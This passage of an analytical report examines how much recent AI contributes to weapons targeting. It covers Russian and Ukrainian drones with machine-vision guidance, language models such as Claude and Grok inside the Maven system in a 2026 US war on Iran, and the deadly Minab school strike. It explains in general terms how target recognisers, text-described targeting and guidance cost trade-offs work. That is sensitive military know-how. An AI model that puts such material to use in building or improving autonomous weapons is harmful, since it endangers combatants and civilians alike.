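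Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the boards to students, developers and startups, and that resellers offer them widely. The boards cost a few hundred dollars. When journalists asked about the S-71M, Nvidia also pointed to the trade in used boards, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. According to The Insider, Nvidia says it can't track each device after sale.

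American officials have called China and Hong Kong major transit points for restricted technology, and Ukrainian authorities estimated in 2024 that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons came through China. Export controls work better on large data-centre chips, which few companies make and few customers buy, than on computer boards that individuals can order by post. Russia would need a few thousand of these boards to equip every V2U it launched over two months at the rate reported in May 2025.

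### After August 2026

Beskrestnov said in early September that Russia was now actively using Molniyas loaded with the characteristics of particular types of building and vehicle. The Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported his remarks from a Telegram channel. If he is right, the software now targets more than propane tanks, including vehicles, which are much harder targets because they move, hide and resemble one another. He did not say how many drones were involved or how often they hit. He had written in July that Russia was using its long-range Gerbera drones to control Molniyas in flight, so a person probably still controls many of them.

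Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25% error rate would matter little, because Russia can launch so many of these drones. That depends on the type of error. If one drone in four misses the right target, Russia needs a third more drones, which is a manageable increase. But if the software wrongly flags 25% of harmless objects, false alarms could far outnumber real targets. In an area with 2 propane tanks and 1,000 harmless objects, a detector that finds 75% of the tanks would report an average of 1.5 tanks and 250 false alarms, so fewer than one report in a hundred would be real. Around a single petrol station with the same 2 tanks and perhaps 20 harmless objects, almost a quarter would be real. This may be why the Molniya's operators sent it to a particular station instead of letting it search the city, although an army that doesn't mind hitting the wrong building has less reason to do so.

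Ukraine is testing such weapons too. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had lost his post as defence minister by late August, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing an entirely autonomous system. Meduza reports that the tests are taking place in Russian-occupied Crimea and that nobody has reported any deaths from them. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in August and September that a human makes the final decision, but this evidently isn't true of everything it is testing.

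On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She reports that Russia has been sending dozens of jet-powered drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, and that analysts think it is using the flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems. This is plausible because ordinary cameras would get much better pictures in daylight. "Autonomous guidance" could mean only that the drones navigated to Kyiv without satellites, and there is no public evidence that any of them chose its own target.

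## Large models in targeting and the 2026 Iran war

Large language models are now used in targeting too, but at headquarters instead of aboard drones. Because they run on servers, their size matters much less than it would on a Molniya.

The best-known case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the system included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. The public evidence falls well short of showing that Claude made the pace of strikes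 possible.

### Which software did what

Most of Maven's jobs are older than Claude's part in it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these jobs at a Palantir conference in March. Maven's map combines intelligence from many sources, which engineers call data fusion. The system also works out which unit is best placed to attack a target and drafts an attack plan, including the direction of approach and the munitions.

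Palantir's documentation lists computer-vision detections and generative AI as separate capabilities, according to CSIS. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage predate all large language models. Maven incorporated Claude only in late 2024, and Defense One calls it an apparent "add-on".

Sources disagree about whether Claude proposed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other modules. The Decoder's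 figure matches the number of targets American forces struck that day, so it probably credits Claude with all of Maven's output.

With an interface of this kind, an officer might type a question, such as which coastal radars have stayed in one place all week. The language model would turn the question into a database search, older software would run it, and the model would write up the results. A detector may have found the radars months earlier. Claude would have saved the officer some time, which adds up over thousands of questions. But if the officer then asked which radar to hit first and accepted the answer, the model would have influenced the choice of target. Nobody outside the system seems to know how often officers asked that kind of question.

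This is roughly how the work divided, as far as public accounts show:

| Task | Software | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting objects in images | Computer-vision detectors | How many targets in Iran they found |
| Combining sources into one picture | Data fusion, older than large models | How much time it saved |
| Searching and summarising information | Probably Claude, at least in part | Which information, and for whom |
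| Listing and ranking targets | Maven; accounts differ on Claude's part | Whether any ranking came from Claude |
| Matching weapons to targets | Maven, perhaps with Claude | Which software made the match |
| Assessing damage | Older software, perhaps with Claude | Whether Claude's reading led to new strikes |
| Approving the strike | People | How long they spent on each one |

Claude wasn't the only language model involved. In June 2026, a US government court brief disclosed that the military had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, in Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. The government was defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*), so it had a reason to stress Grok's military value.

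The Pentagon also banned Claude around the time the war began, after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It kept using Claude until a replacement was ready. Klare reports that OpenAI and others have since taken on Anthropic's role. Officers who used Maven before and after the change could probably say how much the choice of model mattered, but no such comparison has appeared.

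### Whether the strikes would have been slower without it

Earlier American campaigns show roughly how fast planners could work without a language model. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, counted 152 separate targets on its first day, excluding ground forces and missile sites. The first day in Iran had more than six times as many. But most American bombs in 1991 were unguided, and aircraft often needed several to hit one target. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about two-thirds were guided, and the US Air Force counted 19,898 aimpoints struck in the first 30 days.

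| Campaign and period | Struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003, first 30 days | 19,898 aimpoints | About 660 |
| Iran 2026, first day | More than 1,000 targets | More than 1,000 |
| Iran 2026, first 12 days | 5,500 targets | About 460 |
| Iran 2026, first 38 days | More than 13,000 targets | About 340 |

The 2003 figure shows that American forces could strike hundreds of aimpoints a day, for a month, before Project Maven or large language models existed. An aimpoint is a single spot that a bomb should hit, and one target, such as an airfield, can have dozens. Most of the 2003 aimpoints were also on Iraqi ground forces, which pilots and advancing troops often found for themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show that the old targeting staff could have produced 13,000 separate targets in 38 days.

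The first day in Iran is the weakest evidence for Claude's effect because it had the longest preparation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been drawing up targets for a war with Iran for decades, though planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks. With so many targets already identified, the size of the first wave depends largely on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

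A language model should help more once the war has started, when staff have to read damage reports and choose what to hit next. Yet the pace of American strikes fell, to about 290 targets a day from the thirteenth day to the thirty-eighth. The drop doesn't show that Claude was useless, since the easiest and most urgent targets were gone and the pace might have fallen further without it. Faster software can't help much when few targets are left, and by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites.

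Two people who know the system told the Post that Maven and Claude together had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, and Cooper said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days. But they were describing the whole set of tools, including shared maps and data fusion, which already saved a great deal of time before Claude was added. To measure Claude's contribution, someone would have to give similar staff the same targets with and without it. Claude probably reduced the number of people or hours needed for each target by an unknown amount, and a first day of about the same size looks achievable without it.

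### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. In an assessment updated in October, Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Newsweek reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175.

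The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times found from satellite images that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and that the grounds had gained a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to set the missile's coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary investigation.

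An error like that can happen without AI. In 1991, Tomahawks struck aimpoints whose function American intelligence had misidentified. According to the New York Times, outdated maps led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives another example, the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In March 2026, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake at Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources.

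Later reports made the picture more complicated. In July three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that account. In September Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The fullest retelling is a partisan newsletter by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, whose headline is stronger than the findings beneath it. They describe several failures:

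- An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- Staff used Maven to do in minutes the checking of target lists that had previously taken hours. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't.

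That last failure seems to contradict CNN's report of alerts. CNN's sources may have meant a different program, or a general notice that an entry was old. Such a notice is much less likely to stop a busy officer than a message that the building is now a school.

"Over-reliance on AI" in this case seems to mean that people trusted software to make a check it was not making, not that a detector mistook a school for a barracks. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, while the former official who spoke to the Post would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Both could be right if Maven carried an old entry into a new list. No public account describes anything Claude produced about the school.

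An all-human staff working from the same database might have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. The Post's sources thought that older targets might not have received fresh vetting because the operation was so fast and large. Software that lets a few people handle many more targets leaves less time for each. The 90% staff cut also reduced the time available per target, independently of AI.

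Vision software could in principle have helped by comparing new pictures of the site with old ones, a task John Cain wanted a machine to do for the CIA in 1963. But at Minab a person had already spotted the change years before the strike. The information never reached the people choosing targets because it was in a system not connected to theirs, and a better detector would not have fixed that.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The addition doesn't prove fault, but it suggests that such a check was feasible. Language models are fairly good at reading many records and noticing when two disagree, so a large model might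 have been more useful here for checking the intelligence than for speeding up the work. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the strike in a June interview with Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used". He added that he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the models were used. He may have been relying on Pentagon policy, which requires people to select all targets. But the policy isn't evidence of what happened with this target, and the name of the person who approved it is not public.

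The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when Newsweek last checked, although members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, though officials said it had been almost complete for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Almost everything known so far about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect an agency or a programme.

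### Finding a target from a written description

Large models could also be used in weapons as part of the recognition software. An ordinary detector can recognise only the classes of object in its training pictures. By 2024 researchers were working on target recognisers that would look for whatever a user described in words.

Such systems use two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, *x*, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, *t*. Training on captioned pictures adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists. The software then scores a phrase against a picture with

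$$s=\frac{x\cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for a made-up example. Suppose a picture gives (0.8, 0.6):

| Phrase | List | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "a lorry carrying a crane" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "a farm tractor" | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| "an empty field" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

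The user types a phrase, and the software picks out the lorry that matches it. To look for something else, the user types a different phrase instead of collecting and labelling thousands of new pictures. This could be valuable in the first days of a war, the stage at which Maven's detectors failed on Russian tanks for lack of suitable images. But a civilian lorry with a crane would score just as highly as a military one, and the internet captions that such software learns from mention far more farm tractors than missile launchers. A drone sent to attack anything matching the phrase would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because the phrase describes a class of target rather than a particular one.

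The method also predates the current AI boom. OpenAI published CLIP, the best-known early system, in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, after training it on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP sorts whole pictures, and later systems also draw boxes around the objects in them. CLIP's smaller versions have about 150 million adjustable weights, few enough to run on the Jetson boards found in Russian drones, so models that combine words and images could plausibly run on a cheap weapon. There seems to be no documented case of a weapon in combat finding its target from a written description.

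### Intercepted messages, labelling and code

In Ukraine, software also helps people find targets from intercepted communications. WIRED reported in April 2022 that the American company Primer had adapted its tools to transcribe and translate unencrypted Russian radio traffic and pick out militarily important statements. Primer did this months before ChatGPT came out, with smaller language software. Newer models should be better at handling slang, code words and bad recordings, and can summarise thousands of messages at once. An analyst might learn from an intercept that a unit is waiting in a village, and could then send a drone to look. But nobody seems to have counted the strikes that began this way, or compared the older software with the new, in published work.

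Large models may have more influence on the small detectors that drones carry, because they can draw the boxes on the training pictures first, leaving people to correct them. This could save a lot of time. If drawing boxes took 30 seconds a frame and checking them took 5 (both invented figures), five million frames, the size of Ukraine's collection, would take about 42,000 hours by hand and 7,000 with a large model's help. But the small detector could learn the large model's mistakes if tired checkers let them through, for example when the model labels every burnt-out tank as a working one.

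Civilian developers already label images this way, and it would be surprising if arms makers didn't. But there is no good public evidence that a particular weapon's detector was trained on a large model's labels, or that the weapon hit more targets as a result. Examining a wreck wouldn't show how the detector was trained, because its weights look much the same whether people or a model labeled the images.

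Programmers in many industries now write software with chatbots, and according to Nadibaidze, Russian weapons developers can get access to them too. A chatbot could help a small company adapt an open-source tracker to a new camera in days instead of weeks, which matters in a war where both sides keep changing their jamming. Nobody has measured this gain for drone software. To measure it, a manufacturer would have to publish how long its updates took and how its drones performed before and after its programmers began using chatbots.

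## How much of the effect can be credited to recent AI

The weapons described so far used very different software, and some of the best results involved hardly any, though people often credit battlefield effects to "AI" in general. This table compares the main cases. "Working by" gives the approximate date when engineers had a usable version of the technique, even if no weapon carried it yet.

| Case | Main technique | Working by | Combat use | What people did | Evidence | Effect |
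|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Scene matching | 1970s | 1991 | Chose each target in advance | Good, after outside audits | Slightly over half hit |
| Brimstone, radar mode | Hand-written rules | 1980s | 2011 | Found the vehicles, marked the area | Thin: one attack | Seven or eight vehicles seen burning |
| Project Maven | Detector | About 2015 | 2017 | Checked detections, approved strikes | Mixed | Not measured in combat |
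| Kargu-2, Libya | Probably a detector | About 2015 | 2020, if at all | Unknown | Very weak | No confirmed hit |
| TB2, Nagorno-Karabakh | Remote piloting, laser guidance | 1970s | 2020 | Found and chose targets | Good: photographs | About three-fifths of destroyed tanks |
| Last-mile guidance, Ukraine | Tracker | 1990s | 2023 | Found and selected targets | Interviews, one official test | Hit rate reportedly up from 10–20% to 70–80% |
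| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Image matching, detector | About 2015 | 2026 | Chose the petrol station | Fairly good, but code unpublished | Hit a wall, killed three bystanders |
| Claude in Maven, Iran | Large language model | About 2022 | 2026 | Approved strikes | Weak: mostly anonymous | Unknown |

The largest well-documented effect, the destruction of Armenia's equipment, came from drones that people flew. Claude, the newest software in the table, has no measured effect. That may be partly because good evidence can take years to appear. Auditors didn't publish their main correction of the Tomahawk's 1991 record until 1997, and better evidence about Iran may also take years.

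### What ended the delays

Scene matching took more than ten years to get from the laboratory to a war. The RAF first fired a missile in a mode that let it find tanks by itself about 30 years after it wanted one. Detectors reached Project Maven's computers within about two years, but took around ten to reach a drone that used one to choose its aim point. Armies can put new software on a server fairly quickly, but putting it into a cheap, single-use weapon that flies for twenty minutes takes longer, and there has to be a reason that justifies the effort.

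Jamming gave both sides in Ukraine a reason to put machine vision on drones, and the Institute for the Study of War dates their push for it to mid-2023 at the latest. Earlier wars had given designers little reason to worry about jamming. Skydio, for example, built its X2 drone to military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies, because troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 struggled badly in Ukraine in 2022, according to CSIS.

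Cheap computers also helped, though sources disagree on the price. Kirichenko (2025), a researcher at the Henry Jackson Society, reports that AI targeting can cost as little as $25 per drone. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government agency Brave1, says a simple system costs about $150 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*). An ordinary FPV drone costs about $500, according to *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026).

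These prices show how good the guidance has to be. If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *q*, each hit costs *c*/*q* on average. A module costing *m* that raises the hit rate to *p* makes each hit cost (*c* + *m*)/*p*. The module is worth buying if

$$\frac{p}{q}>1+\frac{m}{c}$$

Adding a $150 module to a $500 drone multiplies its cost by 1.3, so the module has to multiply the hit rate by at least 1.3 to pay for itself. A unit that hits 15% of the time without the module needs to hit 19.5% of the time with it, and a unit of skilled pilots that hits 40% of the time needs to reach 52%. Modules that work as advertised would easily exceed these rates, but if they fall short, the unit would get more hits for its money by buying more plain drones.

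Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones came in March 2024. Then a competitor sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, soldiers set them up badly, and by June few units were interested. The technique was old and the kits were cheap, but soldiers still needed training to use them well.

The war also supplied training data. According to CSIS, a volunteer team that later joined the defence ministry trained software in 2022 on footage from roadside cameras. This worked while Russian columns were driving along the roads, but the footage became much less useful once the Russians had left northern Ukraine and the front had settled. The team had to start again with video from drones. It also found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one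 model trained on everything, which counts against crediting the progress of drones to ever larger models.

Mass production probably contributed most to the increase in drone hits. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that Ukraine built 2,000 drones in 2022, 600,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The almost sevenfold rise in output from 2023 to 2025 would have raised the number of hits almost sevenfold even if the software had never improved. CSIS credits last-mile guidance with three to four times as many hits per drone, but few drones had it.

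Better guidance can make up for a shortage of drones, though. The Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW, 2025), a Warsaw research institute, estimates that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. If "several hundred" means 500, a 75% hit rate would produce 375 hits, as many as 2,500 drones would make with a 15% hit rate.

### The date test

Three tests help separate the effect of recent AI from other causes. The simplest is to compare dates, because a technique that worked before an advance can't have needed it. Scene matching, hand-written rules, trackers and detectors all worked years before ChatGPT, so large language models were not necessary for any weapon in the table except, possibly, the Maven system used against Iran.

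Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reaches a similar conclusion about Russia in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). The report judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, but that this "does not reflect a breakthrough in frontier AI". Russian developers put narrow machine-learning functions into drones, often using software from civilian products. One Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer sells for monitoring energy infrastructure, wildfires and the like.

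But the date test doesn't measure how much an old technique has improved. Detectors from 2015 and 2026 work on the same principle, but the newer one may find a small, blurred truck that the older one would miss. CSIS reported in 2025 that the range at which Ukrainian software recognised targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Some of that gain came from better cameras, and other developers reported much worse results, but some of it surely came from recent progress in AI. The date test therefore rules out crediting these weapons' existence to language models, but it is little help in judging how much recent vision research improved them.

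The test also does not measure any help that large models gave with labelling and code. CSIS reports that Russia adapts Western and Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen, for government and military use.

### The substitution test

The substitution test is whether something without AI did the job as well, and for FPV drones near the front, a fibre-optic cable often did. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The Guard switched while AI guidance was getting better and cheaper. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that cables had "turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting".

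Skilled pilots are another substitute. Savchii and Schönborn give a hit rate of 20 to 50% for FPV missions, depending on the pilot's experience, so experience may improve the hit rate as much as some guidance modules are supposed to. But AI has an advantage even where the best pilots do as well, because there are never enough experienced pilots and an army can copy software as often as it likes.

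Cables also limit a drone's range. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian volunteer organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against valuable stationary targets such as radars and jamming stations. Few cables reach that far. Satellite links could cover some of these longer flights, and according to CSIS, one reconnaissance version of the Molniya reportedly uses Starlink, the American satellite internet service. But satellite links cost more, and the company that runs them can cut them off.

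AI probably deserves more credit for long-range strikes than for those near the front. Some of that credit should go to image matching, since a drone attacking a radar that hasn't moved can do much of what a Tomahawk did. A van moving far behind the lines is a harder case. Trench Art's newsletter article *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (July 2026) shows a Hornet drone about to hit one and reports that such drones were "pummeling Russian supply lines". A cable is no use at that distance, and a planner can't know the van's position in advance. Someone with a good radio or satellite link could still fly the drone by hand, so the software's share of the credit depends on how often the link would have failed.

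### The share test

Even a weapon that passes the other tests can't explain much of a war if hardly anyone uses it. Suppose a share *a* of an army's drones have AI guidance and a hit rate *p*, and the rest have a hit rate *q*. The AI-guided drones then make this share of all hits:

$$s=\frac{ap}{ap+(1-a)q}$$

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when it built about two million drones, so the AI-enhanced share, *a*, is 0.005. The middles of CSIS's ranges for hit rates are *p* = 0.75 with AI and *q* = 0.15 without it. The AI-enhanced drones' share of hits, *s*, is then 0.00375/(0.00375 + 0.14925), or about 2.5%. If the other drones had skilled pilots, with *q* = 0.4, the share falls to about 0.9%.

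Some of those guided drones would have hit without guidance. Guidance added only *a*(*p* − *q*) hits, which is 2.0% of all hits for ordinary pilots and 0.4% for skilled ones.

The calculation assumes that Ukraine launched guided drones in the same proportion as it bought them. The true share may have been lower, since Ukraine ordered the first of them only that November, or higher, since some units bought modules themselves. The calculation also assumes that the 75% hit rate applies to all launches of guided drones. If it applies only to drones that had already locked on, and 45% of launches hit, the guided share of hits drops from 2.5% to 1.5%.

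The formula also treats every hit as equal. If commanders saved guided drones for heavily jammed targets that other drones could almost never reach, the guidance deserves more credit than the formula gives it, because *q* for those targets is close to zero.

Official counts provide a rough check on *q*. Ukraine recorded about 820,000 drone strikes in 2025 and built 4 million drones, a ratio of about 20%, which is close to the lower estimate. This ratio could overstate or understate *q*, because heavy bombers strike many times and reconnaissance drones never do.

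Nobody seems to have published the share of drones with AI guidance in 2026, but other figures set rough limits. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, most of them with AI guidance, in about three months of 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If that means 300,000, the Hornets alone were about 1% of the drones used. For an upper limit, if 70% of the National Guard's drones trail cables and all the rest have AI guidance, the share is 30%. A cabled drone could also carry guidance software, but it needs it much less.

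| Drones with AI guidance | Their share of hits, if others hit 15% | Their share of hits, if others hit 40% | Hits added by guidance, if others hit 15% | Hits added by guidance, if others hit 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (2024) | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% (Hornets only) | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% (a guess) | 36% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 30% (the most for the National Guard) | 68% | 45% | 55% | 21% |

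The 40% columns are probably closer for 2026, since jamming doesn't affect the many drones that now use cables. On those figures, guidance added between 1% and 21% of the hits, and even the low end is twice the 2024 figure. Nearly all of the credit belongs to trackers and detectors. Large models would get credit only for the part that came from their help with labelling and code, which nobody has measured.

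### What people mean by "AI"

The same drone can count as an AI drone in one publication and not in another. The Institute for the Study of War uses "machine vision" for software that stores the image of a target and locks on to it. In its June 2025 assessment, the institute did not consider drones with this software "fully AI-enabled", because they couldn't tell targets apart by themselves. It reserved "AI" mostly for more advanced abilities, such as choosing targets and coordinating swarms. CSIS counts the same lock-on software as AI. So the two were not necessarily disagreeing when CSIS reported that AI made strikes several times more likely to succeed and the institute reported three months later that AI drones were not in use at scale.

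CSIS doesn't always use its terms consistently either. Its April 2026 study calls the V2U fully autonomous, but the June paper says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The June paper seems to set a stricter standard, in which the drone takes a goal and works out everything else, including its route. The April study also bases its label partly on the V2U having no parts for communicating with an operator, but other accounts describe a mobile-phone modem on board.

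Kirichenko writes that AI has raised the accuracy of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%, but the same numbers appeared in 2024 as an official's forecast for drones equipped with AI. They can't be right for the whole fleet. With 0.5% of drones guided and hitting 80% of the time, and the rest hitting 40% of the time, the average would be 40.2%. Makarchuk told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the percentage of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling.

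Kirichenko also credits AI targeting with helping Operation Spider's Web hit bombers in their most vulnerable spots, but Shipovich said the AI mainly kept the drones stable and "isn't making decisions about targets".

Manufacturers have an obvious reason to use the broadest meaning. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt announced a large drone, the Grom, that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. By 2023 it was looking to a partner for the swarm software, and CSIS found no evidence that Russia had ever used such a swarm in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

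The term "autonomous" is used just as loosely in Ukraine, so it's safer to ignore the labels and ask who or what did each step of an attack.

### Whether drones have changed war

If drones themselves have had little effect on war, there is less effect to credit to AI. The best-known sceptical argument is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, in *International Security*. They argue that air warfare remains a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. They dispute the claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones and do away with close combat. Their cases are Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which predate the millions of small drones that Ukraine and Russia later built.

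Mandle (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, extends the argument to Ukraine. He argues that drones have not changed strategic outcomes, are losing their advantage to countermeasures, and still depend on people. He reports that FPV drones destroyed only 10–15% of vehicles, usually after mines or anti-tank missiles had stopped them. The essay is dated August 2026 but predicts peace talks in 2025, so its evidence must come from around the end of 2024.

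Later figures are much higher. Kirichenko puts drones' share of casualties at 70–80%. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of strikes at over 95%, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that drones supplied about 60% of firepower at the front and artillery about 40%, according to UNITED24 Media.

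These figures count different things, so averaging them can't settle the matter. A drone that finishes off a tank already stuck on a mine may get all the credit, much as the TB2 did when it filmed another weapon's strike. Drones also record their own hits, and recorded strikes earn Ukrainian units points they can spend on equipment. Artillery that keeps infantry in their trenches produces few such recordings. Still, Mandle's 10–15% figure looks badly out of date.

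Even a 95% share wouldn't show that drones were decisive, because both sides have them. Mandle is right that Ukraine's early lead did not produce a decisive advantage, but a weapon can change how armies fight without changing who wins. Syrskyi described zones as deep as 15 to 20 kilometres in which drones can hit almost anything that moves. The Institute for the Study of War found that from early 2025 Russian drones systematically attacked Ukrainian supply routes behind the front, and it linked these attacks to Russian advances. Air forces used to do this job with aircraft. Whether these changes amount to a revolution depends largely on how the word is defined.

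The best evidence that drones have affected the course of the war comes from drones that used little AI. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia relied on fibre-optic drones to retake most of the territory Ukraine had seized in the Kursk region. Pilots flew those drones by hand. Drones could therefore have transformed war even if recent AI has contributed very little so far.

### The case that recent AI matters

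The strongest case for AI is that it could reduce the number of people needed for each strike. Bondar and Mande report that three to six people take part in a typical FPV strike, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. They argue that only software can overcome this constraint. If one person could supervise a hundred drones, an army short of soldiers could launch far more attacks, even if each drone hit no more often than before. The share test does not measure this kind of gain because it compares drones rather than crews.

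Small steps in that direction already exist. Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer, which lets a group of drones decide which one attacks first and replace one that fails. The software doesn't need a language model, and a few drones on each of those missions is a tiny share of millions of launches. But software could spread much faster than pilots can train. Ukraine doubled its drone output in about a year, and putting guidance in most of the new drones would cost much less than building them.

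Bondar and Mande also think that the most important AI is in the command software that combines sensor reports, assigns tasks to drones and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. They point to Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, and argue that with drones flying about 80% of strike missions, such software "is the warfighting system". Command software is the best place to look for an effect from large models, because these models run on servers and can read messages and reports. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said in 2025 that AI was most useful for sorting through huge amounts of data.

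The date test weakens this argument too. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. Much of its value, like that of Maven, comes from putting everyone's information in one place. CSIS's 2025 study reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but many of the techniques it describes, such as picking out names and sorting messages by topic, are older than ChatGPT. Newer models probably do this work better, but no one has shown by how much, or how the improvement affected the number of successful attacks.

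Some sceptics expect this to change. Mandle thinks swarms of fully autonomous drones could be revolutionary, because human-controlled defences would be too slow to stop them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. NPR reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

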